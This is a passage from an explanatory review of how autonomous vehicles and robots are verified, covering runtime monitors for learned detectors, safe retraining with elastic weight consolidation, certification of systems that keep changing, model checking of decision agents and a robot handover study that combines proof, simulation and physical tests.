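To re-verify the detector, the team tests it in snow and again in the rain, fog and glare it handled before. The team also has to check that the car's decision software copes with the new detector's pattern of mistakes. Each condition needs its own score, because a large gain in snow can hide a loss in glare when the scores are averaged.

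Releasing an update is risky because a software fault can appear in every identical vehicle at once, whereas mechanical parts tend to fail one vehicle at a time. Maple and colleagues therefore treat updates themselves as a threat and require each one to be verified, validated and obtained from a trusted source. Operators watch how vehicles respond, withdraw an update that goes wrong and record their decisions in a log that nobody can alter.

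If a threat becomes catastrophic after time t_c, the operator must complete the cycle of detecting, understanding and responding to it within a shorter time, T. Maple and colleagues accept that autonomous vehicles won't always manage this, and aim to reduce the risk to a level that insurers and society can bear. Their paper describes a method but reports no trial of it.

### A trustworthiness score for predictions

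A classifier usually attaches a confidence value to each prediction, but that value comes from the same opaque calculation as the prediction. In *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions* (2023), Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues, with Eder as last author, looked for separate evidence. When the deep neural network (DNN) reports a person, their monitor checks whether other detectors find a face, a palm or legs in the same part of the picture. These checks supply small parts of the missing specification, such as "A person detection in an image shall include a palm."

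The score for a prediction is a sum over the features z:

TS = Σ β_z · a_z · R_z

R_z is the overlap between the feature and the box around the supposed person. The switch a_z is 1 if the overlap is at least 70% and 0 otherwise. The team set the weight β_z to 1 throughout. The monitor accepts a prediction if its score passes a threshold.

The team tried this with YOLOv5, a popular object detector, on the 902 images of the INRIA Person data set and the 328,000 of COCO, and compared it with relying on the network's own confidence. Precision, the share of accepted predictions that are right, improved by about 40% at low confidence thresholds and not at all at high ones, averaging about 20%. When the monitor's features were faces alone, or faces and palms, it did worse than the network's confidence on a measure that combines precision with the share of real people found, but it did better when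 legs were added.

This score doesn't cover pedestrians whom the network never reported. For those cases, the team added up the areas of all the boxes the network had rejected for low confidence, and treated frames with a large total as suspicious. That improved precision in finding suspicious frames by about 5% on average.

These gains may be smaller in practice. Ghobrial and colleagues tuned the score's threshold for the best results at each setting, which requires labelled images that a car on the road doesn't have. COCO also supplied training images for both the main detector and the leg detector, so the COCO results are weak evidence of performance in unfamiliar surroundings. The feature detectors mostly rely on learning too, and the team acknowledges that these detectors may make errors in unfamiliar conditions.

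### What false alarms mean for the fallback

Suppose that a network makes 1,000 predictions and 20 are wrong. A monitor catches 90% of the wrong ones and also flags 5% of the correct ones, so it raises 18 true alarms and 49 false ones. Only 2 of the 933 predictions it lets through are wrong, so the monitor is useful, but nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false. The table repeats the calculation for a better network and for the same network in bad conditions.

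| Wrong predictions per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |

If every alarm triggered an emergency stop, the car in the original example would make 49 needless stops, each risking a rear-end collision. The fallback should therefore come in stages. After one alarm, the car could slow gently and check its radar, then brake harder if the alarm persists. If successive frames were independent, waiting for two alarms in a row would cut false alarms from 5% to 0.25% of correct predictions, but also reduce the catch rate from 90% to 81%. Real frames aren't independent, because the same odd shadow appears in several frames, so the team would have to measure both rates on real sequences.

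As the network improves, each alarm is less likely to be correct, which may tempt engineers to switch the monitor off. But the total number of alarms is still useful, because a jump from 67 to 220 per thousand suggests that conditions have changed, provided the snow hasn't impaired the monitor too.

### Updating a classifier without erasing what it knew

Retraining a network on a few new images can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which it fits those images and loses much of what it learned before. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced a remedy, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Ghobrial, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *DIRA*, again with Eder as last author, applied it to classifiers that meet new conditions in operation. Retraining minimises this quantity:

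L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σⱼ (λ/2) · F_A,ⱼ · (θⱼ − θ*_A,ⱼ)²

Here θ stands for all the network's weights, L_B is the error on the new data B, and θ*_A,ⱼ is the value of weight j after training on the old data A. F_A,ⱼ, an estimate of Fisher information, is large if a small change to weight j would make the network much worse on the old data. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, most strongly for the weights that matter most to the old data, and the constant λ sets its overall strength. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds 0.2 to the penalty if F_A,ⱼ is 10, but only 0.002 if it is 0.1.

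The penalty replaces the old training images, which the vehicle doesn't carry. The error on those images is shaped roughly like a bowl around the best old weights. The slope at the bottom is zero, so the curvature determines how fast the error rises, and F estimates that curvature. The approximation requires that the original training reached a minimum and used enough data. DIRA therefore stores the original network and its F values on board and starts every update from that network.

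The team tested DIRA on standard image collections with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, fog and snow, at the highest severity. They retrained the networks on 100 labelled images of each kind.

| Image collection | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10C | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100C | 31.4% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 13.8% | 24.7% |

The best of three competing methods reached 22.7% on ImageNet-C, but DIRA has an advantage because it uses labels and those methods do not. It is also unclear how much of DIRA's gain comes from the penalty, which helped most with fewer than ten new images. As the number of images grew, ordinary retraining in very small steps caught up, so that retraining alone probably explains much of the improvement with 100 images.

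An update can still break something that worked. On CIFAR-10C, accuracy on low-contrast images rose from 19.2% to 60.2%, while accuracy on heavily compressed ones fell from 79.8% to 79.5%. The published tables cover only corrupted images, so they don't show how much accuracy the networks lost on clean ones. The penalty discourages changes without forbidding them, and it protects performance on the old data as a whole. An update could correct 100 mistakes in snow and introduce 30 involving wheelchair users. Overall accuracy would rise, and because wheelchair users were rare in the old data, the penalty may have only weakly protected the weights that mattered for them.

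Other researchers had already found limits to the method. In *Memory Efficient Continual Learning with Transformers* (2022), elastic weight consolidation failed to prevent forgetting despite careful tuning, especially when networks had to learn a series of tasks with many classes. Recognising the same objects in fog is a different problem. But *EWGN* (2025) still describes the method as relying on the assumption that a large network probably has a solution to the new task near its old one. If snow requires very different weights, a strong penalty on changing important weights will prevent the network from learning to handle snow, and a weak one will let it forget what it learned before.

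DIRA also needs someone to label the new images correctly. Ghobrial and colleagues leave open how to reassess the vehicle's safety after an update, and suggest that Highway Code assertions or the trustworthiness score might help.

### Approving a product that keeps changing

All this checking takes a lot of work, and regulators have no fixed product to approve because the system keeps changing. Each time a team retrains the network, it must restart its count of failure-free tests from zero unless it can show that the old results still apply. If a team needs three million tests to support its target failure rate, weekly updates would require 156 million tests a year.

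*Towards Dynamic Dependable Systems Through Evidence-Based Continuous Certification* warns that full re-certification might delay fixes for known safety problems. It proposes running the old and new versions of a system side by side under a supervisor, and phasing in the new one once there is enough evidence that it behaves correctly. This seems a sensible way to test a detector. It is less convincing for driving decisions, because while the old version is in control, nobody can see how other drivers would react to the new one.

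FOCETA, a European project on continuous engineering, also set out to avoid complete re-verification by verifying changes incrementally, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. In *Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Bensalem, Katsaros and colleagues describe a process that alternates between design with virtual testing and deployment with operation. They use the same formal specifications to state requirements precisely, judge test results and monitor the system in service. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers work up to October 2023, reports demonstrations on automated valet parking and the infusion of anaesthetic drugs. It also reports that FOCETA significantly shortened design and verification times, but gives no figures.

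This is close to Eder's idea of models that are used both at design time and at runtime. But FOCETA depends on precise formal specifications, while Eder expects specifications to be flexible. FOCETA's updates go through development and testing, which can give a regulator a series of fixed versions to examine. DIRA instead changes the network on the vehicle, so 10,000 cars in different weather could end up with 10,000 different classifiers.

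A regulator could instead approve a fixed checker for the part of the system that changes. In another European project that CORDIS describes, a system verifies each action in its current surroundings just before taking it. The checker could stay the same while the planning software changes. But like the Highway Code assertions, the checker would often depend on a learned detector to perceive the surroundings.

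When Chance and colleagues reviewed standards in 2023, most still assumed testing before deployment. The European aviation regulator's first usable guidance on machine learning covered only systems that assist a human. FOCETA has since contributed its parking example to ISO PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, and Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* project works on over-the-air updates and the documents that regulators need.

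Maple and colleagues would have regulators judge the operator's process by measures such as the probability of detecting a threat and the speed of deploying a response. Speed is easy to audit, but the probability of detection is much harder to establish because an operator can't count the threats it never noticed.

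## Combining proof, testing and monitoring: Eder, Michael Fisher and others

Proof, simulation and monitoring each leave gaps, and Eder has argued since at least 2015 that engineers have to combine them. In her slides for a workshop that year, *Theorem Proving and Testing for Autonomous Systems*, she concluded that "No single technique is adequate for an entire design/system in practice." She says almost the same in later slides. The University of Bristol's *Verification & Validation*, an undated page from her laboratory, recommends rigorous proof, simulation with intelligent test generation, and field testing.

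According to the University of Liverpool record of the workshop's panel, Eder took Kashai's remark about the limits of model checking to mean that researchers needed a wide range of other techniques. She urged them to design robots "for verification" and said she would like to do more research on runtime verification. When the panel discussed engineers who distrust automatically generated controllers, she described a chip-verification tool with a "WHY button" that lets an engineer trace a result back through the logic of the design.

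Model checking needs a model with a finite number of states and rules for moving between them. For a robot that hands objects to people, a state might record whether the robot is holding the object, each sensor's reading and how long the robot has waited. The engineer writes a property in temporal logic, such as "the robot never lets go before all the sensors indicate that the person is ready". A program then follows every possible sequence of steps. If a sequence breaks the property, the program prints it as a counterexample. If none does, the property holds for the model. Each added detail multiplies the number of states. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow about a billion combinations, so engineers have to leave most of the physical world out of the model.

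### Fisher's division of labour

Michael Fisher, a professor of computer science at the University of Manchester, designs robots around a part that model checking can verify. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher (2021) recommends using machine learning to recognise patterns and adapt, and an explicit software agent to make decisions. The agent is a belief-desire-intention program, the kind Eder's group used to simulate people, but here it runs inside the robot. Its beliefs are stored statements such as "there is a person ahead".

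The team can then prove properties of the agent, test or monitor the feedback controllers, and try out the whole machine. Fisher notes that such trials often give users and regulators more confidence. He described much the same combination in a June 2024 talk, *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems?*, with runtime monitoring as an important component. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to regulation by dividing a system into three layers and discussing how to certify each.

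Certification usually assumes a finite list of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and deal with one by one. Fisher wants an explicit agent because nobody can complete that list in an open environment, so he wants to verify how and why the system makes its choices. He also distrusts probabilistic models of the environment because, he argues, all of them are wrong, often very wrong, and nobody knows by how much.

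Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain how the proof works. The obvious safety property is that nothing bad ever happens:

□ ¬bad

The box means "at all future moments". Proving this for a car would require a faithful model of the road, the weather and everyone nearby. Dennis and colleagues prove a more modest property:

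□ B ¬bad

B stands for "the agent believes", so the property concerns only the agent's beliefs about its situation. The team shows that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe. The team works out which perceptions can reach the agent, and the model checker tries every combination of them, so nobody has to model the world that produces them. If the team knows something about that world, such as how quickly the car can brake, it adds this as an explicit assumption and derives further properties. In some cases the model checker can check the agent's actual program and not just a model of it, though this is much slower. Dennis and colleagues applied the method to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and adaptive cruise control. They state that the guarantees cover the system's decisions and not their external effects.

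### A pedestrian the car does not recognise

Suppose a team has proved that its car's agent always brakes when it believes a person is ahead. One evening the image classifier labels a man in a dark coat as a shadow and reports a clear road, so the agent keeps its speed and the car hits him. The proof is still correct, because it covers only how the agent acts on its beliefs and not whether those beliefs are true.

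Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, including Fisher, use a similar example in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024). A car required to stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian must perceive the person, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Verifying one of these steps may be feasible, but they consider it much harder to combine the results into a claim about the whole system. As an illustration, if a car detects 99% of pedestrians in time and its brakes work 99.99% of the time, it still fails to stop for about one pedestrian in a hundred, even if the agent making its decisions is flawless.

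The proof can still reduce the harm from false beliefs. The model checker tries every combination of perceptions, including contradictory ones, such as when the camera shows a clear road but the radar detects an object. The team can prove that the car slows down in that case. However, both sensors could miss the same person, perhaps a child behind a parked van, and only testing can show how often that happens.

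Monitoring can check some of the proof's assumptions. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, describe monitors that detect when an assumption behind a proof no longer holds, so that the agent can take into account that its expected behaviour is no longer guaranteed. They also describe monitors that predict problems. For example, a drone's monitor should warn, while there is still time to turn back, that the battery will soon be too low for the return trip.

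In his 2021 slides, Fisher warns against relying on monitors alone, calling it "far too popular" to build an autonomous system, let it do what it wants and use runtime verification to flag anything bad. One reason, given by Leahy and colleagues, is that a monitor can detect weakened brakes in a car but can't by itself decide whether the car should brake earlier, stop altogether or keep to less hazardous roads. In Fisher's design, the agent can make that choice, and the team can verify how it does so. Monitors also depend on sensors. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), Ferrando and Malvone point out that traditional runtime verification assumes accurate perception, which a faulty sensor can't provide.

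### One handover checked in three ways

Eder and Fisher co-wrote *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016), which shows what combining methods can add. The seven researchers again used BERT2, the robot torso from Eder's coverage-driven study, and asked how often it would successfully hand a table leg to a cooperative person. Their target was 95% for a hypothetical factory and 60% for a research laboratory.

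They began with a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a property is to hold. In their model of about 300 lines, the person always behaved correctly and each sensor was right 95% of the time. The calculated success rate was 99.9995%. The modelled robot kept taking readings until all three sensors agreed, so it could fail only by running out of time after 100 seconds.

Next they ran 100 simulations, and 80 succeeded. In the other 20, the robot dropped the leg while picking it up or carrying it, which the formal model did not include as a possibility. To see which result was closer to the truth, they had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. It dropped the leg three times, so the fault was real but less frequent than in the simulations.

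Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot lost its grip twice, failed to register the person's pull seven times and misjudged the position of the person's hand three times. Webster and colleagues used these results to correct the simulator. They gave the simulated objects more realistic physical properties, added errors in tracking the leg, and let the simulated person pull more gently. In 500 new simulated runs, the success rate was 87.8%.

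The formal model was harder to fix. When they entered the measured sensor error rates, it still gave almost 100%. They had measured how often a sensor spoiled a whole handover, but the model applied that rate to each reading and then let the robot try again. Once they allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, the result fell to 90.0%. Adding the dropped legs and a rare software crash brought it to 88.0%, which a short calculation reproduces:

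(1 − 0.0714) × (1 − 0.0306) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

| Evidence, in the order produced | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Model checking with assumed sensor accuracy | almost 100% |
| First simulation | 80% |
| Physical experiment | 88% |
| Corrected simulation | 87.8% |
| Corrected model checking | 88.0% |

The researchers tuned both models to the physical results, which makes the final agreement less impressive. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the match overstates the simulator's accuracy and that the experiment alone would have given a similar figure. If the 100 trials were independent, 88 successes would also be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 80% to 93%.

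The disagreements are better evidence for Eder's claim. Model checking alone would have led the team to conclude, wrongly, that the robot met the factory target. The simulations also exposed a fault that the volunteers never encountered. In one of the 500 runs, the control program crashed because the motion planner took too long to respond. At that rate, a team that ran only 100 trials would have an 82% chance of missing the crash.

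Webster and colleagues checked other requirements too, without trying to make the methods agree:

| Requirement | Model checking | Simulation | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold if the person is not ready | probability 1 | 53 of 53 passed | never arose |
| Release if the person is ready | probability 0.88 | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Always time out, release or decide not to release | probability 0.998 | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
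| Never close the hand when the person is too close | not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
| Start at restricted speed | not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | not modelled | never arose | 90 of 90 |

The results for the release requirement show how the robot's belief about a person's readiness can differ from the truth. In simulation, the team's assertion counted a person as ready only if the sensors reported it, and the robot passed every time. In the physical tests, observers judged readiness, and the robot failed ten times. The 53 simulated passes in the first row also depended on sensor reports. The simulated person was ready in all 500 runs, so the sensors must have wrongly reported otherwise in those 53. The model checker's perfect score in that row doesn't help much either, because the model assumed that the person was always ready and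 that the sensors never falsely reported readiness. None of the three methods tested what the robot would do with a person who wasn't ready.

BERT2 had no learned component. The same comparison of methods could work for a system that learns, but the physical trials would need far more variety than ten volunteers and one table leg provided.

Other researchers combine the same kinds of evidence differently. *IDDMBSE* (2026) describes a framework in which model checking, testing and runtime monitoring share one model of the system. A safety argument can then draw on a single source, which makes the evidence easier to keep consistent. But Webster and colleagues warn that methods that share a model also share its errors. They built their simulator separately from the formal model, so it could reveal the dropped table legs.

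### Where Eder and Fisher differ

Eder and Fisher were among the thirteen contributors to *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons, Khastgir et al., 2019), published by the British self-driving company FiveAI. The report puts simulation at the centre of verification, since road testing alone could take billions of miles for every new version of the software. It recommends coverage-driven verification for finding failures and formal verification for an identifiable decision-making component. The report doesn't attribute passages to individual contributors, but this combination fits the work of both Eder and Fisher.

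It also includes a warning about proofs that rest on a poor specification. One mathematical definition of blameless driving would limit a car to 10–15 mph when passing a child near parked cars, though the contributors say people drive safely there at 20–25 mph. A car proven to follow that rule could still hold up traffic.

Eder and Fisher differ mainly in where they start. In much of her work, Eder starts with a robot's existing code and looks for effective ways to test it. Fisher starts with the architecture and asks for an explicit agent that a team can verify. If a company trains one neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, Fisher's method has no agent to verify. Eder's simulation-based testing would still work on such a car, although it could only find failures, not rule them out.

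In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report on a workshop that Fisher took part in, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe this choice as a compromise. Symbolic components such as agents are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned components usually scale better. The handover study is one of the eleven workshop cases in the report.

The two researchers' methods overlap, however. Eder has worked on proofs of navigation code and complete test suites for train controllers, and Fisher treats testing as indispensable. Both want engineers to think about verification when they design a system, though Eder's navigation study concentrates on the programming language and Fisher on the architecture. Fisher cites the handover study in his slides. Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, including Fisher, write in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*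 (2023) that verification "cannot, and should not, rely on one approach". Eder's and Fisher's work can also be combined in one car. The trustworthiness score from Eder's group checks whether a reported person is really there, which is the sort of belief Fisher's proof takes as given.

### Seshia and Sifakis

Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, studies when a false belief becomes dangerous, a question Fisher's proof doesn't answer. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia addressed it in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), using an emergency braking system with a learned obstacle detector. They wrote the safety requirement for the whole car in temporal logic. A computer can score each simulated run by how close the car came to breaking the requirement, and use the scores to search for worse runs.

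Their method compares a detector that is always right with one that is always wrong. If the car stays safe in both cases, the detector's answer makes no difference. If it crashes in both, a better detector wouldn't help. The search for misleading images can then concentrate on situations where only the wrong answer leads to a crash. The formal requirement concerns distances and speeds, so nobody has to define a pedestrian or a car in pixels. But a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

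Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for his part in developing model checking, thinks that correct behaviour is not enough to make an agent trustworthy. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), he distinguishes behavioural properties, which an observer can judge from inputs and outputs, from cognitive ones, which depend on what the agent knows and how it decides. A car that runs a red light may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but give priority to something else. An observer can't tell these two cases apart, but they need different repairs.

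This is close to Fisher's concern with why a system makes a decision. An explicit agent stores its beliefs and goals, so an engineer can look up the reason for a decision, whereas a neural network has no such record in a form engineers can readily check. Sifakis favours modular architectures that combine learned components with symbolic reasoning, and sees a trend toward them, but he stresses how hard it is to link sensor data to symbolic knowledge.

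He also connects how an agent reasons to the value of its test results. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance in a test. If the car's agent is rational in his sense, it responds consistently to logically equivalent situations, so the result should still hold when engineers add traffic in other lanes that doesn't affect the task. A learned detector offers no such assurance because the extra vehicles change the image, so each new arrangement may need its own test.

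Sifakis puts the acceptable failure rate for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour, which he considers impossible with current AI components. To show that rate at 95% confidence through testing alone, a team would need about 300 million representative hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. A large fleet could collect those hours sooner, but only if its software stayed the same throughout.

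### What cheaper proofs change

AI has much weakened a common objection to formal verification, that it takes too much expert labour. Verifying the core of the seL4 operating system, for example, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic reported on a project with a partner, Theorem, in which its AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One of the results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

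Tools like this could automate much of the manual translation and remaining proof work in Eder's earlier navigation study. They could also make it practical to prove more about the agents in Fisher's designs and to repeat the proofs after each update.

In the handover study, the longest model-checking run that Webster and colleagues report took about 50 seconds on a laptop. The difficult part was building a model that matched the robot, and a faster prover would have produced the same mistaken figure of 99.9995%. An AI system could also help to write models and specifications, but engineers would still need simulations and physical trials to check them.

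Proofs that take less effort will help most with decision-making and control software, where engineers can specify what they want. Learned perception will still lack a specification, but engineers may have more time to test the detector on unusual clothing, bad weather and partly hidden people.
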